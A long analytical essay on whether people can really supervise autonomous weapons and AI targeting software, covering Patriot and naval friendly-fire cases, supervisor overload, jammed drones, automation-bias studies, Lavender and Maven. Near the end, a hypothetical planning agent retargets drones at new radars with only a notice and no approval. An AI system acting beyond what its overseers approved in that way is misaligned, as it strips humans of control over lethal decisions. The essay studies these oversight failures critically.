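*Machine Failing* counts three friendly-fire incidents among the Patriot's 12 engagements in the war. In one of the three, an American F-16 destroyed a Patriot battery after the battery's radar locked on to it, so the Patriot itself fired wrongly in two of the other 11. In the remaining nine, it fired at Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged eight of those nine interceptions successful and the ninth probably successful. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths.

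Two mistakes in 11 is a terrible rate, but coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the Patriot shot down only about one friendly flight in 20,000. Enemy missiles were so rare among friendly aircraft that even a system that mistook just one flight in 4,500 for a missile would raise as many false alarms as true ones. A supervisor in those conditions has to question every alarm, which takes more time than is available when the alarm is real, as half of them would be.

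The panel found that the largely automatic procedure suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war, and it recommended more operator control. After the second shootdown, the Air Force went further and let Patriot crews fire only with its specific authorisation. Hawley objects that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to get permission, so the order took the Patriot out of the fight. The approval requirement prevented wrong engagements partly by making correct ones impractical too, though luckily no more missiles came.

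### When minutes are too short

More time to intervene has not always saved lives either. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. According to *Machine Failing*, four minutes passed between the aircraft's appearance on radar and the decision to fire. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft would.

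The display had no indicator for whether an aircraft was gaining or losing height. Operators had to subtract altitude readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper, during a battle. An engineer who had served on ships with earlier systems had argued for such an indicator in the 1970s, without success. The computer may also have reassigned the airliner's track number, without alerting the crew, to an American aircraft landing on a carrier. In terms of the timing condition, a poor display lengthens the time operators need to understand the situation, and their determination to intervene can't make up for that delay.

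A recent case shows how long the later steps can take. On the night of 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American Super Hornets returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. One hit its target after the two airmen had ejected, and the other passed a plane's length or two behind the second jet. The Navy's investigation, as Seck reports in *Five minutes of chaos*, found that staff with the carrier group saw signs of friendly aircraft on the supposed missile's track and then heard a radio call to stop shooting. The officer on watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

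The missiles had taken about a minute. By the time commanders understood the mistake, it was too late for the first jet, though an order could still have protected a third aircraft that the ship had targeted but not fired on. Identification equipment had been failing for weeks, and the data link between ships and aircraft had been down for about three hours that evening. Both of these naval cases show how long experienced crews can take to recognise a mistake and act on it. A supervisor of an automatic weapon would have to do this faster. The cases are not evidence about machines choosing targets, because people decided to fire in both.

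### Taking back control

Hawley summarises considerable evidence that operators who have handed control to a machine are slower to notice something abnormal than operators doing the task themselves, and then take longer to step in. An American general described air defence duty as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley attributes the panic to having to rebuild a picture of the situation that an operator in direct control would already have.

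Training can narrow an operator's picture of the situation. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills needed to track other aircraft had declined.

Experiments with self-driving cars have measured the delay. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, had 26 people ride in a simulated car that drove itself, sometimes monitoring it and sometimes reading a newspaper. When the car signaled them to take over, without any emergency, the fastest needed about 2 seconds and the slowest about 26, though most took around five. Drivers would presumably have hurried more in an emergency. But these drivers didn't have to notice that something was wrong, because the car signaled when to act,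 and they had no ambiguous target to judge.

For weapons, the spread of intervention times matters more than the typical time. If supervisors need 10 seconds on average to intervene and have only 12, many interventions will still come too late. A designer who wants supervision to work has to plan for the slow cases.

### One supervisor and many weapons

So far, each supervisor has watched a single weapon. Suppose that one person watches *N* weapons, that each weapon proposes or begins *r* engagements a second, and that reviewing one engagement takes *s* seconds. The supervisor's load, meaning the share of time that the reviews would fill, is:

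load = N × r × s

If the load reaches 1, reviews arrive as fast as the supervisor can finish them, and because they arrive irregularly, the queue grows without end.

If 40 drones each find a target once every 10 minutes, their supervisor receives four requests a minute. A supervisor who needs 20 seconds to check each target can handle only three a minute, so the load is 40 × 1/600 × 20, or 1.33. The backlog grows by one request a minute and reaches 60 after an hour.

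With 20 drones the load is 0.67, so the supervisor can keep up on average, but requests still have to wait when several arrive together. In the simplest queueing model, where arrivals and review lengths both vary at random, the average delay including the review is *s* / (1 − load), which here is 60 seconds. On average, a request waits 40 seconds for a 20-second review, even though the supervisor is idle a third of the time.

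The table uses the same model and supposes that the intervention window is 30 seconds.

| Drones | Load | Average delay, including review | Reviews finished within 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 | 30 seconds | 63% |
| 20 | 0.67 | 60 seconds | 39% |
| 25 | 0.83 | 2 minutes | 22% |
| 29 | 0.97 | 10 minutes | 5% |
| 40 | 1.33 | Grows without end | Falls towards zero |

One person overseeing 29 drones would intervene too late in nearly every attack, but an army that checked only whether the load was below 1 could still assign them all to that person and conclude that every attack had human oversight.

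The effect of overloading a supervisor depends on the supervisor's power. Drones that need approval wait for it, and some targets escape. If the supervisor can only veto attacks, the drones attack on schedule. With 40 drones, even a supervisor who ignores every expired request can check at most three-quarters of the attacks, and the rest go ahead unchecked.

An experiment with simulated missiles suggests that operators' performance declines before the load reaches 1. Cummings and Guerlain (2007), in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, had 42 US Navy personnel redirect missiles in flight to urgent new targets while doing other tasks. Each managed 8, 12 or 16 missiles. With 16, their performance and situational awareness dropped markedly. Cummings and Guerlain proposed that performance declines once an operator is busy about 70% of the time,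 a level that 21 drones would reach in the example above. Their participants were assigning missiles to targets, though, and catching a machine's mistakes may be harder because most reviews find no error.

Real attacks also come in bunches. If 20 drones reach an enemy column and all find targets at once, the last review finishes after 400 seconds, however low the average rate is over the afternoon. Attackers who fire many missiles at the same time deliberately create this kind of backlog for defenders.

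In Ukraine, a typical strike still takes three to six people for a single small drone, far from one person supervising 20. CSIS, which reports that figure, argues that only software can reduce it. Anduril already describes teams of its drones under "the command of a single human operator", according to Just Security. An army can limit each supervisor's load by adding supervisors or by having software forward only the doubtful cases, but the second option works only if the software can identify those cases. The Patriot's false missile would probably not have been forwarded, because the computer had classified it as a missile.

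### The exemption for the fastest attacks

Under the American directive, supervised weapons can be exempt from senior review when they defend crewed bases, ships, vehicles and aircraft against "time-critical or saturation attacks". The exemption relies on supervisors when they are least able to intervene, because a time-critical attack leaves them little time to act and a saturation attack gives each of them more engagements to check.

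The directive's definition of an operator-supervised weapon requires that operators be able to end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. If a gun's crew has 15 seconds to intervene but needs 16, the gun arguably does not meet the definition during that attack, so the exemption should not cover it. The Pentagon can avoid this conclusion by pointing out that the definition concerns what the weapon was designed to allow. It can also treat one mistaken burst as acceptable damage when a ship is at stake, in which case the supervisor's job is to prevent the next one.

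There are good reasons for the exemption. It covers only materiel targets, and a missile has nobody in it. It also covers only local defence, so the crew of a ship or base should know roughly what else is nearby. Armed forces have decades of experience with such weapons. Most importantly, a ship or base that doesn't fire automatically will often be hit. Despite the Patriot's failures, Hawley accepts that a high level of automation is clearly necessary against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, because people checking each one would be overwhelmed.

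The restriction to materiel protects people less than it seems to. An aircraft counts as materiel whether or not anyone is flying it, and a rule about intended targets cannot protect people when the system misidentifies its target. Both Patriot shootdowns began when a computer misidentified an aircraft as a missile.

The Department of Defense also interprets "local" defence broadly, including networked defence of a base by a weapon located elsewhere, whose crew may have no view of the area it protects. The separate exemption for weapons that defend drones and uncrewed vessels does not mention local defence or time-critical attacks. This exemption is also harder to justify, because no crew dies if an uncrewed boat sinks. It is hard to see why a weapon that risks hitting a crewed aircraft to save an empty boat should need less scrutiny than one that searches a valley for tanks.

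Experience with a weapon helps only to the extent that conditions stay the same. The Patriot had been in service since 1984 and had fired at Iraqi missiles in 1991, when there were reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. In 1992, Hawley wrote a paper warning about the automatic mode. The Army took the 1991 war as proof that the system worked, then used it in 2003 when the skies were full of coalition aircraft. The directive requires the armed forces to monitor whether a changed environment calls for new tests, even for exempt weapons. But moving an exempt weapon from the open ocean to a busy strait does not by itself trigger a review by the senior officials.

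Senior review would make officials outside the programme examine what the weapon does when nobody can intervene, though it would not give operators more time to intervene. For exempt weapons, that examination is left to the ordinary legal reviews and tests, and the Pentagon is now speeding up those reviews and tests for counter-drone weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memorandum of 28 September 2026 under which legal reviews should take no more than 10 days once the reviewers have the information they need. Services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, which is reasonable when drones are attacking a base. But the exemption is easier to defend for a gun on a ship in open water than for a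 network of weapons around an airfield, where friendly aircraft are always close and hurried reviewers may miss how little time the crew will have.

### Weapons that lose their link

A gun's crew can usually reach its controls by cable or on foot, but the supervisor of a distant drone needs a radio link. If jamming cuts that link during flight, a drone that passed the override test at takeoff no longer passes it, because no command can get through, however long the window for intervention.

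Jamming, hills, distance and the curvature of the Earth can all break the link between a drone and its operator. CSIS reports that most drones then fall out of the sky or drift off course, so losing the link usually ends the attack. Armies therefore have reason to want drones that can carry on without a link, and the fighting in Ukraine has pushed both sides towards them.

The Operation Spiderweb drones could adjust their flight path after losing the pilot's signal and still detonate on impact, though operators had already chosen which groups of aircraft to attack. Russia's V2U reportedly does not need an operator to make that choice, but how well it works is uncertain. CSIS wrote in 2026 that nobody had fielded a drone that could reliably be called autonomous from end to end, and that Russia had come closest with the V2U, but in the same analysis it also described Russia as "already fielding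 fully autonomous systems". The software CSIS describes as routine in Ukraine has a narrower role, recognising targets and helping with navigation.

When a drone loses its link and finishes an attack on a target that a person chose, the risk depends largely on the time between last contact and impact. Suppose an operator picks a military lorry on an empty road and the drone flies at 30 metres a second. If the link fails 300 metres away, the drone hits the lorry 10 seconds later, and little is likely to change in that time. If the link fails 6 kilometres away, the drone takes 200 seconds, and a bus could pull up beside the lorry before it arrives. The operator would call off the attack if they could, but they can't see the bus or reach the drone. Neither the need test nor the override test distinguishes the two cases.

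A lost link also makes it harder to deal with targets that scatter, like the six tanks in the valley road example. In a similar case from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that breaks up before the drones arrive. The brigade can choose targets again or recall the drones if the link still works, but if it has failed, the drones can either abort the attack or search for tanks that may not belong to the original formation.

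The directive's definition of an operator-supervised weapon requires that operators be able to intervene even if the weapon system fails, and its glossary lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. Together, and perhaps unintentionally, these passages mean that a drone whose only abort command travels by radio does not qualify as operator-supervised, because jamming can block the command. A ship's gun with a physical switch avoids this problem. The Pentagon could reply that the definition requires a design that allows intervention, not one that survives every kind of failure, but that reading would leave the words about failure with very little effect.

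An engineer could solve the problem by making the drone abandon its attack whenever it loses contact. But an enemy could then stop the attack by jamming the link with a cheap transmitter. A compromise is to let the drone finish its attack if a person chose the target and the drone was already within a few seconds of impact when the link failed. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600 worked in much this way.

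### Design, mode or actual conditions

These cases raise the question of what a classification should describe. Classifying a weapon by its design is practical because testers can examine the design before anyone buys the weapon, and the classification does not change in the middle of a battle. But a design can include a stop button that the operator has too little time to use. For example, the Patriot in automatic mode was by design under human supervision throughout.

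Classifying a weapon by its mode comes closer to describing what it is doing, but the F/A-18 case shows the weakness of relying on mode. The officer who ordered the launchers to ready misunderstood what the batteries would do next, and the classification gives little protection if the people in charge can get it wrong.

Classifying a weapon by the actual conditions of its use would be the most accurate method, because those conditions determine whether anyone can intervene, but it would be the least useful for most purposes. A lawyer who reviews a weapon years before its first use cannot know how fast the incoming missiles will be or whether the enemy will jam the link. If the class changed with these conditions, an enemy could turn a lawful supervised drone into an unsupervised one by jamming its link, and the commander would learn of the change only afterwards.

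It is better to classify weapons by design and mode, but to attach conditions to any claim that a human supervises them. The designers would have to state the shortest window, the most simultaneous engagements and the longest break in communications for which they have shown that real operators can still intervene in time. A gun might count as operator-supervised against one slow missile in open water and as unsupervised against six fast ones. Its crew might be right to use it in both situations. In the second, however, nobody could justify using it by saying that a sailor was ready to switch it off, and the officer who set it to automatic would be accountable for what it did.

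## Operators who can intervene but do not decide

A person may have plenty of time to stop a weapon and still leave the choice of target to a machine. Suppose an analyst has ten minutes to review a target that a computer proposes, and approves it after ten seconds without opening the file. Under the need test, the weapon that strikes the target is not autonomous, because it could not have attacked without the analyst. Critics object that the computer chose the target and the analyst only approved it.

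The computer in this example runs a *decision-support system*, software that proposes or ranks targets for a human who formally decides. The critics' argument has four premises:

1. If a person must approve every target, the need test classes the weapon as non-autonomous.
2. People who review a machine's proposals approve almost all of them, including the wrong ones.
3. If a person would approve whatever the machine proposes, the machine in effect selects the targets.
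4. A machine that in effect selects targets is dangerous in the same ways as an autonomous weapon.

If all four are true, the test passes systems that it should catch.

### What the argument needs

The premise about classification is correct, because neither the American directive nor the Geneva text sets a minimum for how carefully a person must select a target. Neither document includes Crootof's condition about time to evaluate the target.

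The premise about shared dangers is only partly true. A decision-support system can mistake a school for a barracks, just as an autonomous weapon can. But the officer who approves its proposal knows which building the missile will hit and roughly when, while the crew that launches a Harpy doesn't know what it will hit or when. Investigators can also question that officer about the particular target.

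Whether the machine "in effect selects" depends on what the reviewer would do with a bad proposal. An officer who approves a hundred sound proposals may still be a safeguard, if that officer would have rejected a proposal to strike a school. A high approval rate therefore proves little. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 990 are correct. A careful officer who approves all the correct ones and catches eight of the ten mistakes approves 992, while an officer who never looks approves all 1,000. Their approval rates are almost the same, but the second officer approves ten wrong strikes and the first approves two.

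Software can also do much of the selecting before even a careful reviewer sees the targets. War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes this from ordinary over-reliance, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the computer recommends. If a program shows the commander 50 of 10,000 possible targets, the commander never sees the other 9,950. The commander can still reject a school that appears among the 50, so this filtering has less effect on whether mistakes are caught than on whom and what an army attacks first.

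The argument therefore depends mostly on the premise that people approve wrong proposals, which experiments can test.

### Experiments on trusting machines too much

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, when people follow bad advice, and errors of omission, when they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm.

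Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each person saw ten pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each one was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, randomly right or wrong, that was described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. They changed it 23% of the time. After AI advice, people with the least background in AI switched in an estimated 20% of rounds, compared with 25% for people with a modest background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it.

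These percentages include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure willingness to take advice more than bias. The participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, when guessing would have produced 2.5. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice from a system they believe someone has tested.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They looked for errors only in the easier rounds, where a careful person could see the right answer. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the rounds with AI advice, and the civilians in 9.0%. For only the rounds where the advice was wrong, the estimates are about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians,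 adjusted for differences such as age and skill. The cadets also switched their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser, human or AI, as thoroughly tested.

People deferred far more in a task that gave them little information. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) simulated drone strikes with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked as containing enemies or civilians, and then had to recall how one of them had been marked. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their answer 58% of the time in the laboratory and 67% online. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72% to 54% in the laboratory and from 65% to 41% online, which is worse than guessing. The robot had told them that it could be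 wrong, but nobody told them how often it was right, so they could not easily discover that its advice was random.

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes an Australian experiment with a contrary result. In it, 81 trainee officers watched video clips of a stranger approaching friendly soldiers and chose whether to shoot or hold fire. Some clips carried labels like those from image-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels made a statistically significant difference to the trainees' choices. The trainees could usually see for themselves whether the stranger held a rifle or a camera, and the researchers had warned them that the labels might be false. A group of 81 is also too small to rule out a modest effect.

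These results are compatible if people rely on a machine mainly when their own evidence is weak. The Australian trainees trusted what they saw, while Holbrook's participants had only a blurred memory. An analyst at a headquarters is somewhere in between. The analyst can't see the target but can check the machine's proposal against files and satellite images, which takes effort.

Some of what looks like automation bias may be ordinary deference to a colleague. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, then asked them to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imagined war. When advised to minimise total deaths, 49% of cadets with the robot and 48% of those with the human changed their answers. Nearly all of those who changed did so again when the adviser recommended the opposite.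 Replacing the software with a human analyst would not necessarily make the person who approves the strike more independent.

### Experiments on trusting machines too little

People can also reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which researchers call *algorithm aversion*. The most relevant evidence comes from *Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026. The study tested a replica of a real targeting aid on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from software than when it came from human intelligence officers. The gap was widest when many civilians were likely to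 die, and it disappeared when participants received more detail about the target. The study found no automation bias.

This is strong evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically obey a computer, though Shereshevsky warns against relying on a single study. The evidence does not show that they would catch a computer's mistakes, because officers who approve human recommendations too readily could be somewhat stricter with software and still approve too many bad targets. Giving reviewers more detail raises approval of the software's proposals relative to human ones, which is an improvement only if the proposals are sound.

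At West Point, Kahn and colleagues report that both cadets and civilians failed to follow correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. They acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer. The number of rounds in their totals suggests that the measure also counts people whose first answer was already correct, so true aversion to AI advice is probably much lower.

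Outside the military, the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the tasks. Studies of experts doing work similar to their own jobs found weak evidence of bias or none.

That is reassuring, but an army would field only targeting software that is usually right, unlike the advisers in most experiments. The adviser in the aircraft tests was wrong about half the time. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. The aircraft tests also could not detect errors of omission, because participants always received advice before they could change their answer.

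The premise that people approve nearly everything, including mistakes, is therefore false as a general rule. It is most plausible when reviewers cannot easily check a proposal themselves, when the software has usually been right, and when their superiors want many targets quickly. The critics' argument holds for decision-support systems used in those conditions, but not for all such systems.

### Lavender

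Israel's use of Lavender in Gaza is the best-known alleged case of rubber-stamping. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers, who described Lavender as a program that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. The officers said that it had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war. By their account, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was male, although the army knew that the program was wrong in about 10% of cases.

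If those numbers are right, reviewing all 37,000 names would have taken one person about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks, and about 3,700 of the names would have been mistakes. Checking the target's sex would have caught very few of these mistakes.

The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people soldiers could attack, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. According to an article in the legal journal *JUSTICE*, a founding principle of Israeli operations is that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force. The article acknowledges that automation bias is a challenge.

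Outside researchers disagree too. *Black Box Warfare* repeats the figures of 37,000 targets and 20 seconds, attributing the 20 seconds to "reports", in a passage that a reader quoted on Schneier on Security. Relying on a later Washington Post investigation, Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They think the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept.

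That explanation shifts responsibility but doesn't resolve the problem. If commanders decided what score was enough to make someone a target, the program still applied their criteria to individuals. The Geneva text treats a weapon that does this without human intervention as autonomous. Whether Lavender's use fits that description depends on what an analyst did between the score and the strike. The public record establishes that Israel used software to help generate targets, but not how carefully people reviewed them.

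### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States' Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence for military planners. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that an Army corps used it to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq War. During the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, American forces used Maven to generate and prioritise targets, and struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the operation, said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when.

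On the first day, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab and killed 123 children, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which draws on a Bloomberg report about the Pentagon's investigation. A UN-backed fact-finding mission put the total dead at more than 150 and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so the account of what went wrong comes from officials who spoke to reporters.

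Those officials described several failures:

- The school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and the main American targeting database still listed it as military.
- An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019, but recorded them in a system with no connection to that database.
- The order for an overwhelming first assault left less time to finalise targets, after cuts to the staff who work on protecting civilians.
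- Some personnel relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence.

Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, points out that the reporting does not establish that an AI system decided to attack the school. The false entry was in the database regardless of the software, and planners with paper maps might have made the same mistake.

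Palantir's reply and the officials' account can both be true, because a program can work as its maker intended while its users rely on it for a check it does not perform. If the officials are right, the staff made an error of omission by taking the absence of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was sound. Palantir has since built tools that look for factors that would disqualify a target, according to a source who spoke to Bloomberg, so software could apparently do some of this checking.

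Maven's contribution is harder to determine. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but planners may have reviewed many of them weeks before the war, so the pace of the strikes does not show how long anyone spent reviewing the school. Satellite images had shown walls, separate entrances and a playground for years. Someone who checked a recent image to see whether the site was still military would have had a good chance of seeing the mistake. The most important thing the unpublished investigation could reveal is whether anyone checked.

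Under the need test, no autonomous weapon was involved, whatever the investigation found, because people approved the target and the missiles flew to it. The revised American targeting doctrine does address the danger, with an instruction to the armed forces to avoid "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", as NDTV reported. But the over-reliance at Minab happened under human oversight that was at least formal.

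### Meaningful human control

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the term *meaningful human control* in 2013. It argued that a person who presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts them, without a clear idea of what is happening, does not meaningfully control the weapon.

The phrase spread before anyone had worked out exactly what makes control meaningful. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions. The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. The *tracing* condition requires that the system's acts trace back to at least one person who understands what the system can do and knows that others may rightly hold them responsible for those acts.

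Neither condition requires a human act after activation. A Phalanx in mid-ocean could satisfy both if it fires only at the kinds of targets its captain intends and the captain understands how it can go wrong. A strike can also fail both even though a person approved it. American planners had good reason to spare a school in Minab, but the targeting process did not respond to that reason because the database described the building wrongly. Staff who expected Maven to flag old intelligence also misunderstood what it could do. The tracing condition might still hold if someone else in the chain understood, but outsiders cannot yet know whether anyone did.

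The American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" sets a different kind of standard from "meaningful human control". A commander can exercise judgment well and still be wrong about what the weapon will do. Control also depends on the outcome, so it fails if the system does not respond to the commander's reasons, however carefully the commander thought. The word "meaningful" implies a minimum that applies to everyone, which "appropriate" does not.

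The usual objection to meaningful human control is that nobody can test for it. Engineers cannot design a system to meet a standard of "meaningful", and two honest inspectors could disagree about whether the same targeting cell meets it. In the Lieber Institute's *The Law and LAWS*, Major Bryan Jack, an American military lawyer, notes that states have failed to define "human control" in more than a decade of talks. They have proposed meaningful control, oversight, agency, appropriate judgement and several other terms, and none has majority support. Jack argues that existing law already governs these weapons adequately.

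Defenders can reply that the law of war already relies on vague words. Nobody has a formula for "excessive" civilian harm, but commanders and courts apply the term. The objection is also awkward for the United States, because its own term, "appropriate", is at least as vague as "meaningful".

A better reply is that parts of the standard are testable. An army could slip known false targets into its analysts' work and count how many they reject. It could also record whether they opened the images and how old the images were, and ask them which mistakes the software cannot detect. These tests measure the quality of human review much more directly than a rule that someone must press a button. Governments would still have to agree on how many false targets analysts must reject. The objection is therefore stronger against meaningful human control as a definition of autonomous weapons than as a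 requirement for how armies use them.

### Whether decision support belongs in the definition

States could close the gap by extending the definition of autonomous weapons to software that recommends targets, as a Geneva draft briefly did in 2024. The main reason is to stop anyone from avoiding the definition by adding a person who only approves the machine's choices, a loophole that worried some states in Geneva. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* also emphasises how people work with the machines, and rejects the belief that the main risks of military AI come from increasing autonomy.

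The reasons against including decision-support software in the definition are stronger. It would be hard to write a definition that covered all support for targeting but not digital maps and programs that estimate blast damage. Many rules for autonomous weapons, such as a requirement to self-destruct, make no sense for a program that ranks buildings. The law of war would still apply to the strike even if the definition left out decision support. The ICRC accepts that commanders may take such software's output into account, but insists that humans make the legal determinations, including whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and remain responsible for them.

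Decision support also creates a problem of scale that has little to do with who selects the target. Shereshevsky gives the example of human analysts who find a hundred lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds fifty a day, about 180 times as many. Armies have always left many lawful targets alone, partly because they could not find or attack them all. If software removes that limit, destruction can grow enormously even when every recommendation is correct and every reviewer is careful. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany suggest a stricter proportionality rule for strikes that rely on such software. The rule could make a strike presumptively unlawful if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, or allow these strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky admits that "high-value" is hard to define and that the rule could encourage an enemy to hide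 among civilians.

Decision-support systems therefore need their own rules, covering the age of the evidence, the reviewer's access to it and the reviewer's record of catching mistakes. Crootof's exception should still apply, so that a weapon counts as autonomous if the people who approve its targets have no real chance to reject a bad one. An army could contest that classification with test results showing how many planted errors its reviewers had caught.

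## Military software that acts in many steps

The American directive and the Geneva text both describe a weapon that a person switches on and that then selects and attacks a target. This description fits the Phalanx and the Harpy well, because in each a single machine does everything after a single human act. It fits poorly when a commander gives an order to a program, which passes work to other programs that direct dozens of weapons for days. Such an operation has no single weapon, no obvious moment of activation and no single act of selection.

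### A planning agent at work

Suppose a commander tells a planning agent (an AI agent that directs other machines) to suppress the enemy's air defences in an area 40 kilometres square. The agent sends reconnaissance drones to look for radars and missile launchers. It picks 24 of 200 possible sites, ranks them and assigns one attack drone to each. A staff officer approves the list at 6 a.m. and the attack drones take off.

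By 9 a.m. eight drones have hit their targets, the defenders have shot down six, and ten are still circling. The reconnaissance drones have found four radars that were not on the list, and the agent calculates that these radars guided the missiles that shot down its drones. It changes the plan, sending four drones to attack the new radars and the other six to the highest-ranked sites left on the list. The staff receive a notice of the change, but nobody approves it.

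People could have stepped in at every stage.

| Stage | What a person could do | What that person would see |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the order | Set the area, the deadline and any forbidden targets | A map with no targets on it yet |
| Sending sensors | Redirect a reconnaissance flight | Planned routes, but little sign of which places nobody will look at |
| Building the list | Strike out a site | 24 entries, each with a location, a type, a confidence score and a picture that may be hours old, but not the 176 sites the agent left out |
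| Ranking | Move a site up or down | The order, perhaps with a short reason |
| Assigning drones | Approve or reject each pairing | A drone, a target and an expected time of attack |
| Flight | Recall a drone | The drone's position, and video if the link works |
| Final approach | Abort the attack | A few seconds of video, or nothing if the enemy is jamming the link |
| Replanning | Reject the changes | A notice that the plan has changed, perhaps without the four new targets marked |

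Few of the eight chances to intervene in this operation let anyone judge a target, so it is less well supervised than it looks. The commander who gives the order knows its purpose but has not seen any of the radars. The operator watching the final approach can see the target but has no time to check what it is. A person sees particular targets with time to examine them only while the agent is building the list and assigning the drones. Replanning repeats both steps when the staff are busiest, and the new list looks mostly familiar. An officer who approved 24 sites at dawn could easily mistake the 9 a.m. notice for a routine update. Mistakes can also build up from one stage to the next, as they do in civilian agents.

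### What counts as the system

Nobody chose the four new radars as targets, so the attacks on them appear to be the work of an autonomous weapon. That classification depends on what lawyers count as part of the system.

| Boundary | US directive | Geneva text |
|---|---|---|
| One attack drone | Neither autonomous nor semi-autonomous, on a literal reading | Out of scope |
| The planning agent alone | Not covered, because it is not a weapon system | Out of scope, because it includes no weapon |
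| The agent and the drones | Autonomous | In scope |
| The agent, the drones, the sensors and the data links | Autonomous | In scope, with the sensors as components |

Under the directive's wording, the single drone is neither autonomous nor semi-autonomous unless the agent that directs it counts as part of the weapon system. The drone receives its target from outside rather than selecting it, so it is not autonomous. No person selected the target, so it is not semi-autonomous either. This is a good reason to include the agent.

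States argued about the same boundary in Geneva. The expert group's December 2025 rolling text described a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. Sari explains in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that functional integration suggested a component belonged to the system only if the weapon needed it to operate. That would include a missile's launcher but not a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without the data.

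By that test the planning agent resembles the weather station, since a person could give the drones their targets by hand. A government could have used the phrase to exclude such agents. Other delegations read it more broadly. According to the United Nations transcript of 31 August 2026, New Zealand thought the important point was that the components operate together to enable identification, selection and engagement. That reading clearly includes the agent, because these drones cannot select anything without it. The United States proposed referring to components "whose integrative functions enable the system to" do these things, and South Korea supported the change as a clarification.

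The adopted text refers to components "operating together". The chair said that this means the same as the old phrase, but Sari doubts it in EJIL: Talk!, because components can operate together in much looser combinations. In a network, one sensor may find a target in the morning and another in the afternoon, and any of several programs may validate it. Nobody can then determine in advance which combination is the autonomous weapon. Because the text classifies a system by what it is *capable* of, a sensor might also count merely for being able to feed data into an attack.

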